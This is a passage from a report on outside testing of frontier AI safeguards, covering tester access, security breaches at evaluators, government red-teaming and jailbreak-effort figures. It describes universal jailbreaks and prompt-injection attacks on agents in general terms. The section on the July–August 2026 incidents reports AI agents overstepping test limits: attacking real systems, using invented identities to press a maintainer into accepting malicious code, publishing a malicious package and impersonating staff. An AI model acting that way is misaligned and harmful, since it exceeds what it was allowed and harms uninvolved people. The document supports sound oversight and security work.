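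The most likely error is a false negative, in which a tester misses a real danger. A safeguard tester may never try the attack that works, and an outside tester measuring capabilities may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Access to the raw chain of thought can help with the second problem, because it may show that the model could have answered but refused.

Testers can also report false positives. A reply may sound alarming but be wrong or contain only textbook information, and a tester without expertise in the subject may not be able to tell. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and context reduce both false positives and false negatives, because testers can repeat a surprising result and check it against internal evidence.

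Outside testers also have trouble reproducing their own results because companies replace models and adjust classifiers. If an attack works in March and fails in May, the company may have fixed the weakness or replaced the model, or the attack may have failed by chance. Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies to keep older versions available to evaluators after replacing them.

Testers can combine early access with attacks on the released product. In 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the system worked and where to look for weaknesses. The team later attacked the released product, so any weakness it found was one that customers were exposed to.

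### Intellectual property and staff time

Companies have reasons to limit access. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary and that companies should protect training data and model weights. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's internal design, including the size of one of its layers. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Evaluators' own systems can fail too. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured test environment at Irregular let models reach the public internet.

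Most of the proposed remedies come from industries that already admit inspectors. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire, access limited to what each person's task requires, logs of every file opened, and rooms on company premises where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. For access to the model itself, they favour structured access, in which evaluators run grey-box or white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the company cannot share directly.

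Newer techniques might reduce the need for trust. An evaluator could test a model inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment, without either side seeing the other's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a claim about its data without revealing the data. Neither technique is ready for routine use on large models. Charnock and colleagues say that both need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves still require every party to be online at the same time.

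The intellectual-property objection is much stronger against AL3 than against the access OpenAI and Anthropic provided in 2025. Neither company listed model weights or training data among what it shared. A red team mostly needs prototypes, classifier scores and policy documents, which would do little to help a competitor copy the main model. A leak of these would mainly help people trying to defeat the safeguards, so the company has more reason to worry about the tester's security than about the tester's commercial ties.

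The demand on staff time is a harder objection to answer, partly because measures to prevent leaks add to it. Staff have to set up accounts, read logs and escort visitors. OpenAI did custom engineering for UK AISI and met its team about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. Charnock and colleagues propose standard terms, such as those in AEF-1, to shorten negotiations, and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation. These would reduce the overhead, but not the hours engineers spend building test versions and explaining the system.

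Charnock and colleagues also argue that, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. But a company that volunteers for a black-box test has shown only that it finds black-box tests worthwhile. Their better evidence is that companies have already supplied most of the model access in AL2, including fine-tuning, log-probabilities and classifier scores, though in separate arrangements rather than all at once. This suggests that AL2 is feasible for a large developer and a tester it trusts, but not necessarily for every qualified tester. While each arrangement takes this much work, companies will probably reserve the deepest access for a few partners.

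## Security risks of giving testers unprotected models

Companies also have a security reason to reserve deep access for a few partners. Anyone who steals a tester's login to a helpful-only model can get answers that the public version refuses. A leaked list of working attacks is harder to contain. The company can cancel a stolen login within minutes, but copied attacks keep working until it repairs the safeguard, which may take days or weeks.

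Leaked weights are worse still, because the company can't cancel access to the copies or repair them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and a full copy soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

In their framework for secure access, Hurel and colleagues rate these dangers as low, medium or high for each kind of access. They rate write access, which lets a tester retrain a model or remove its safety controls, as the most dangerous overall. Evaluation results are among the least dangerous, but they still get a high rating for accidental exposure because leaked findings can show attackers a model's weak points. Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and call them indicative. According to RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, Google sponsored the project, and the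 taskforce included people from Google DeepMind, METR, FAR.AI and Irregular.

### Testers as targets

The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole one of the keys that let its software send requests to models, and used it for three weeks. The attacker spent about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. A researcher had left the key on a personal server whose login check failed. The key worked only for public models, which any paying customer could use.

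METR was slow to notice partly because its staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from large evaluations. A thief using a red team's account would be even harder to spot, because the red team normally sends harmful requests and the company may have turned off bans for the account, as OpenAI did for UK AISI.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems, using AI agents to search for flaws. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database should have held only material from public models, but it also contained some outputs from more sensitive ones. METR counts models with their safeguards disabled as sensitive. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it.

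Companies' fear that testers will carry secrets to rivals also affects what they let embedded evaluators publish. In October 2026, companies were discussing whether to have employees observe the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Such a bar would protect trade secrets but weaken safeguard testing, because a team that has just broken one company's classifier is well placed to check whether a competitor's has the same flaw.

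### The incidents of July and August 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next two weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI reported that models had also attacked real systems during tests run by outsiders. These tests measured the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards, so the testers had reduced or switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

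UK AISI's incident began with a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

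Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. OpenAI says its model used a credential that another company's agent had left in public view. UK AISI was testing several companies' models at once, and their agents had affected one another through the open internet.

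UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, which means they had not escaped from their test environment. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. UK AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes went outside that scope even when they had everything they needed.

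Irregular unintentionally gave OpenAI's models internet access during testing, as the firm acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It had told the models that they were offline, but an error in the environment left them connected. In one exercise, the target's invented name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the simulation.

After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found the problem in six, according to its post as quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular. In one case a model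 published a malicious software package, which real computers downloaded and ran.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the review was incomplete. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone undetected for about seven months. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and staff noticed the omission only while assembling records to show METR.

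These failures matter for safeguard testing because UK AISI and other outside testers do both kinds of work, and red teams use helpful-only models for comparison. A red team that defeats the cyber safeguards of a model that can operate a computer also has an agent much like those in UK AISI's runs, so its environment needs to contain the agent from the first attempt. With biological safeguards, the main risk is that someone steals or leaks the harmful text the testers have extracted.

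### Notice, pauses and new controls

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and both published accounts the next day. Before publishing, UK AISI informed GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left and notify the users involved. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and says affected third parties have been told.

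Notifying victims promptly matters because they may not detect the intrusion themselves. Two of the organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, according to a commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that it had resumed them by 31 August, with a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers can therefore still remove the safeguards that limit a model's hacking while the classifier stays in place to contain the model. Anthropic also set requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic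 scanned 481 million transcripts*. OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects from testers on isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly and require staff to justify each grant of access. It would monitor evaluations while they ran, because in July its general security monitoring had sent an alert only after data had left. It would also redesign the tests on the assumption that a capable model may overstep its instructions, and add checks that the intended solution works.

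On 1 October the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it had made these changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes as the first phase of the work. By October the institute had also built a simulation of the July behaviour, in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Cyber-range testing has continued, and in December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, working on their own, had broken into a hardened simulated company network, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

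Tighter controls make a test less realistic, because real attackers can use the whole internet. The controls also protect only the organisations that adopt them. In October, agents in an alignment evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents reached no private data.

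### Rules for secure access

RUSI's framework, published two months before these incidents, sets out technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. Like Charnock and colleagues, it suggests expiring credentials, session logs and least privilege, which limits access to what the task requires. A tester checking one classifier, for example, could connect only to that classifier. RUSI adds multifactor authentication and hardware security keys, which make stolen passwords less useful. Contracts would require testers to report breaches and to pass a security assessment before they get access.

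These controls would have helped more against METR's thieves than against the July incidents. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks, human or technical errors, and misbehaviour by the model, but concentrate on the first two. They say little about containing an agent that attacks outsiders while a legitimate tester is running it. They assign each control to the developer or to both sides, never to the evaluator alone, although the environments that failed in July belonged to the evaluators. The framework covers only private evaluators, so it would not have applied to UK AISI.

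Anthropic has since applied a version of tiered access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees in the top tier have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Company-issued devices let Anthropic keep confidential files on machines it manages, though evaluators can still remember what they saw after they leave.

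METR's rules partly address that problem. In a policy published in February, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working on an unreleased model may see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename, even among themselves. New staff practise fielding sensitive questions in mock interviews. The policy also warns against less obvious leaks, such as revealing a project in a calendar entry or confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model, which lets a listener work out by elimination which models it can access. Staff can reach METR's systems only from approved devices, automated tools search the logs for signs of intrusion, and METR keeps a record of slips and near-misses.

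The thefts and probing that spring tested these rules. Separation worked in March, when the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to sensitive models. It partly failed in May, when sensitive outputs ended up in the wrong database. METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public services onto separate infrastructure and tightened its rules on keeping credentials on personal machines.

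None of these measures would let a company find out whether an error discovered today had affected a test it commissioned months ago. Irregular, for instance, traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one fault in one evaluation scenario. The SC Media commentary proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, its network rules and the safeguards that were on. Customers could then ask whether a fault had affected their past tests, and evaluators would have to notify them even if the fault was found during another customer's test. For a safeguard test, the record would also show which layers the testers had attacked.

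Keeping more records gives thieves more to steal. Hurel and colleagues want contracts to require testers to destroy data, and a red team's transcripts are an obvious candidate for destruction because they contain working attacks and harmful answers. But Anthropic could trace its January incident only because the transcripts still existed. Testers could keep the configuration records, which would be of little use to a thief, and leave the transcripts on the company's servers, but the company would then control the evidence that any later investigator needed.

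## Government teams testing company safeguards

UK AISI and CAISI attack a company's safeguards repeatedly while its engineers change them, which lets the government teams find weaknesses and check whether the repairs work. The most detailed accounts of this work are the companies' September 2025 posts and the system cards for later models.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025

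UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a repeated cycle. A team of AI red-teamers and biosecurity specialists looked for universal jailbreaks in a prototype, testing both individual replies and the whole product from end to end. The team reported each weakness to OpenAI, which triaged the report and strengthened the safeguard, and UK AISI then attacked the new version. OpenAI's engineers joined roughly weekly meetings to work on particular flaws.

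UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports in roughly three months. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training to address gaps in what the classifiers had learned. The end-to-end tests found configuration flaws that let malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. Testing one classifier at a time would probably have missed these flaws, because every classifier can work as intended while some content never reaches one.

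OpenAI also kept the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against its monitoring systems and tested later versions against them. This guards against old flaws coming back but is a weaker test of how the systems handle new attacks, since a monitor improved using a known set of jailbreaks will usually do better on that set than on new ones. UK AISI's retests are more informative because the team could invent new attacks each time.

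*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express, describes the same cycle from the testers' side. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said of the companies, "They try to fix it, report something back to us."

According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the full moderation system's safeguards were "substantially strengthened" during the work. OpenAI benefits from that verdict, though misreporting a government partner's view would have been risky. UK AISI's short post on the collaboration gives no results, so outsiders can't check how much stronger the safeguards became.

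It is even harder to tell how much of the improvement was due to UK AISI. Over the same period OpenAI ran its own tests and worked with other outside groups, and it counts more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. Some of the flaws UK AISI reported would presumably have been found anyway. OpenAI could have measured UK AISI's contribution by keeping a second copy of the safeguards, repairing it using only the other findings, and asking a fresh team to attack both copies. That would have been expensive and would have left known flaws in the second copy, though only in a test version.

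The number of reports is also difficult to interpret without knowing how many flaws remained, since a dozen reports could mean that the safeguards were weak or that the testers were thorough. A company with two red teams could estimate the total number of flaws the way ecologists estimate the size of an animal population, from the overlap between two separate catches. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, a second, independent team finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's list, so its 10 are probably about a third of the total, which suggests about 30 weaknesses, 12 of them still undiscovered. Teams with similar habits would find more of the same flaws, making this estimate too low, but even a rough figure would be more useful than a count of reports.

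### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can browse websites and use a computer on a user's behalf. In July 2025, CAISI specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says that, under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

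CAISI at first thought the flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers because the product's other protections blocked them. It later got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The testers had also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the vulnerabilities.

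CAISI's team had expertise in both conventional security and testing model behaviour, so it saw that the two software flaws were serious in combination. A conventional security team might have rated them minor, and a team that tested only the model's behaviour might not have found them.

UK AISI tested whether a malicious customer could get dangerous help from the product, while CAISI tested whether an outsider could turn the product against an innocent customer. The kind of flaw CAISI looked for may also be quicker to fix. Engineers can often correct a software bug in a few lines of code, whereas fixing a jailbreak may involve retraining a classifier and checking that it doesn't block legitimate users. So the one-day repair is a poor guide to how quickly companies fix jailbreaks. OpenAI also chose which example to publish, and it does not mention whether CAISI retested the fix.

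### Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI each tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after the models' release. Anthropic reports that some early classifiers were vulnerable to prompt injection, and that others failed to recognise harmful content when testers had encoded or disguised it. The government teams also built automated systems that strengthened weak attacks, and these had recently produced an effective universal jailbreak. By the time Anthropic published, it had patched the prompt injection flaws and improved its detection of disguised text, but was still using the automated jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

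The testers developed a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's standard detection methods, and Anthropic responded by restructuring the architecture of its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. A patch may stop a particular jailbreak and its close relatives, but attackers can still look for a variant that works. A redesign can remove the weakness the variants share, but it takes more work and may introduce new flaws, so the new design needs testing from the start.

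Anthropic thinks sustained work helped the teams find more complex weaknesses than single evaluations would have. That is plausible, since testers who already know a system don't have to relearn it for each version. But Anthropic doesn't report how many flaws the teams found, how many hours they spent or how often their attacks worked, so readers can't compare the early and later rounds. Anthropic also runs public bug bounties, and says these bring in many varied reports while expert teams find subtler problems.

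### A nuclear classifier built with government knowledge

In these tests, the companies designed the safeguards and the government teams attacked them. For nuclear weapons, the U.S. government also helped decide what the safeguard should look for. A private company has trouble doing this alone because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for U.S. nuclear weapons, and with the department's national laboratories.

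NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. From that work, they compiled a list of indicators that separate conversations about building nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier.

NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from NNSA's examples, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using NNSA's feedback, and they repeated the process.

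In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The prompts it missed were 5.2% of the nuclear weapons prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were about nuclear weapons. If the test had 400 prompts, about 108 were benign. With a sample that small, the actual false alarm rate could be nearly 3% even though the test found no false alarms.

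Even a low false alarm rate matters when real threats are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 nuclear-related conversations is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 11 would be correct. A company could use such a classifier to choose conversations for closer review, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

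Anthropic ran into a version of this problem after deploying the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude traffic. During events in the Middle East that drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who didn't know it was running. These detections are better evidence than the results on artificial prompts because the red-teamers weren't writing to fit NNSA's list, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of their prompts the classifier missed.

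Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so other companies could copy it. A similar approach could help in any domain where a government knows more about the danger than the company does, as long as officials can put that knowledge in a form they are allowed to share.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's red team had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The forbidden information they drew out was almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. The institute also compared how much expert time it took to jailbreak the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a publicly known vulnerability that worked on 98% of requests. The second took more than seven hours and required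 a new, more complex attack, which worked on 89%.

The institute describes the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours as a 40-fold increase in effort, and expects that a novice would need far longer. The gap exists partly because someone had already published the first jailbreak. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply that existing attack, while the seven hours include inventing a new one. A company can greatly increase the 10-minute figure just by blocking jailbreaks that are already public.

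The institute anonymised the two systems and did not say whether the same company made them. Safeguards vary a lot between companies. In the same report, one company's recent model took 30 minutes to jailbreak for biological requests, and another company's took at least ten times as long. If the 40-fold comparison involved two companies, some of the increase may reflect differences between them rather than progress over the six months.

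Protection also varied within a single model. In one case, a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, while one for another kind of harmful request took 10 minutes. The institute found that some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. It suggests that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend without hindering honest users, and that companies build some monitors for only one category. Jailbreaking a model with public weights took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model.

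The institute found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into developing, testing and deploying them. If that is right, government testing will do little to improve a company's safeguards unless the company is willing to spend engineering time fixing the flaws testers find.

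The institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. A given capability gets cheaper to build over time, so less careful developers will eventually offer it too. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay the point at which criminals get cheap access, giving governments and defenders time to prepare.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists the institute's February 2026 announcement of an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such an attack may take little of a person's time but a lot of computing power, so testers would have to report both.

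### Cyber safeguards in 2026

The published results from 2026 are less encouraging, and they mostly concern hacking. UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That round of testing ended without a retest of OpenAI's final fixes.

UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and repairing GPT-5.6's safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, UK AISI had privileged access and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact on public benchmarks, and some let it complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks before launch,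 but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because a serious cyber-attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model. If each turn needed its own jailbreak, and each jailbreak had a 90% chance of working, an attacker would get through 50 turns in a row only about once in 200 tries. A universal jailbreak that keeps working over a long task removes this obstacle, and UK AISI found several.

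OpenAI had searched for such attacks itself, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard type of AI chip. It tested the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further protections. Blocking this one attack is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop others, since UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks.

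OpenAI's monitoring was also weaker for hacking than for biology. On the company's own difficult test cases, the monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biological content and 80.6% of high-risk cyber content. This fits the 2025 figures, in which biology was among the best-defended domains. Hacking is probably harder to monitor because defenders and attackers ask for much of the same help, some of which OpenAI deliberately allows.

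Four private organisations also red-teamed GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. Because they and UK AISI were attacking the same family of models, OpenAI may have been able to estimate how many weaknesses remained from the overlap between their findings. It published no such estimate, only that it had dealt with the known weaknesses.

OpenAI then described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to new training techniques and cites offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. OpenAI had tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and with new automated attacks. The overview does not name the outside testers or give the time they needed, so readers can't compare Astra with the hours UK AISI needed for the two earlier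 models.

### CAISI's agreements and Britain's access

The agreements that CAISI announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, so evaluators can use secret information about weapons or cyber-attacks that they could not bring to a company's office. Government experts may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

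CAISI did not break down the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by then, but many of them probably measured capabilities. CAISI says developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can thoroughly assess national security risks. Those tests would not cover the safeguards on the public version. However, according to the announcement, the agreements support voluntary product improvements, so they could include work like CAISI's on ChatGPT Agent.

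UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day, and its description includes safeguard testing. But the institute's position with the two companies it knew best became less secure later in the year. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, before their release. In September, however, Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners could use. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of U.S. organisations.

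Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* gave the opposing argument that withholding one model might be a one-off decision rather than a policy, and suggested that the next launch would show which it was.

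On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until U.S. authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior U.S. official calling this the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so the policy does not always exclude it from pre-release testing.

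As reported, the request is for U.S. officials to test first and does not ban British access. But if a company keeps its launch date, UK AISI may have no time left to test before the release.

Outsiders would have trouble measuring how often this happens. In January, a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Without a list of the models UK AISI has and has not tested, outsiders cannot tell whether its published findings are typical. The institute says it found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but companies may have withheld systems with weaker or stronger safeguards.

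## Nonprofits, security firms and public competitions

Private testers attack many of the same safeguards as UK AISI and CAISI, but get access to them in other ways. A company may invite a nonprofit or a security firm to test a model before launch, or offer the public money for finding flaws. Once a model is on sale, testers can also attack it without the company's help and publish the results.

### Invitations before launch

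OpenAI worked with the nonprofit FAR.AI to test GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that the new safeguards protected against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse better than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. FAR.AI still bypassed all the real-time safeguards, which act during a conversation, and OpenAI mitigated the weakness before deployment. The bypass did not test slower measures, so OpenAI might still have noticed a criminal using it and banned the account.

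The public learns much less from a test like this than the company does. The newsletter doesn't include how many hours FAR.AI spent or what access it had, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards failed within an afternoon or held for weeks. FAR.AI planned to publish more after a disclosure period.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5's reasoning model, or about 12 hours each on average. The total covers violent attack planning and prompt injection as well as biology. OpenAI grouped the campaigns by whether testers used an internal research platform before deployment, the API or ChatGPT.

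Some of these campaigns compared models and others listed flaws. In one, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to plan violent attacks with GPT-5 and o3 side by side, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5's answers safer 65% of the time. This shows an improvement over o3, but not that either model was safe. In another campaign, two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection against ChatGPT's connections to other services. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI updated its safeguards before release and planned further work on the other risks.

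Microsoft, a commercial partner of OpenAI, also tested GPT-5 with its own red team, which used more than 70 internal experts and ran almost a million automated conversations. The team concluded that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model, and that tailored attacks over several turns succeeded only occasionally and with a lot of effort. This is consistent with FAR.AI's full bypass, because a model can behave well in nearly all conversations and still have one reusable flaw. Microsoft mostly judged the model's behavior across 18 areas of harm, while FAR.AI looked for a single way through the safeguards.

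OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are less exact about human effort, so it is hard to tell whether outside testing has grown with the models' abilities.

### Bounties, competitions and alliances

In a bug bounty, the company decides which flaws qualify and how much to pay for each, and it usually pays only the first person to report a flaw. It pays nothing for failed attempts, so a bounty is a cheap way to get many people to look for flaws.

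A large group of less skilled testers can be more likely to find a flaw than a few experts. If each of five hired experts has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If 1,000 members of the public each have only a 0.2% chance, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86%. The crowd does worse if its members all copy the same attacks from the same forums, and better if they come from many languages and professions.

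*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. An alliance like this should catch problems that a small team in one country would miss, such as a safeguard that works poorly in a regional language. Unlike with an open bounty, the company also knows who is testing.

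Bounties produce poor evidence that a safeguard is strong. A company that receives no reports for a month doesn't know whether a thousand people tried and failed or nobody tried. Someone who finds a flaw may also keep it secret. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, compares jailbreaks of the strongest models to zero-day exploits, the attacks on unknown software flaws that criminals and governments buy. He estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to find such a jailbreak. An expert whose time is worth $100 an hour, and who expects to spend 120 hours with a one-in-four chance of success, would need a prize of at least $48,000 to break even.

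Competitions deal with part of this problem. The organiser chooses the models, forbidden goals and closing date, and records every attempt, including the failures. It can then calculate success rates, compare models that faced the same contestants and share the data with governments. UK AISI used the results of a public competition to compare models' resistance with their scientific ability. But contestants want to win, so they may concentrate on the easiest targets and make few serious attempts against a well-defended model.

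### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

Invitations and bounties don't give the public a fair comparison between companies. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI tried to fill this gap for a wider set of dangers by publishing a ranking of models already on sale.

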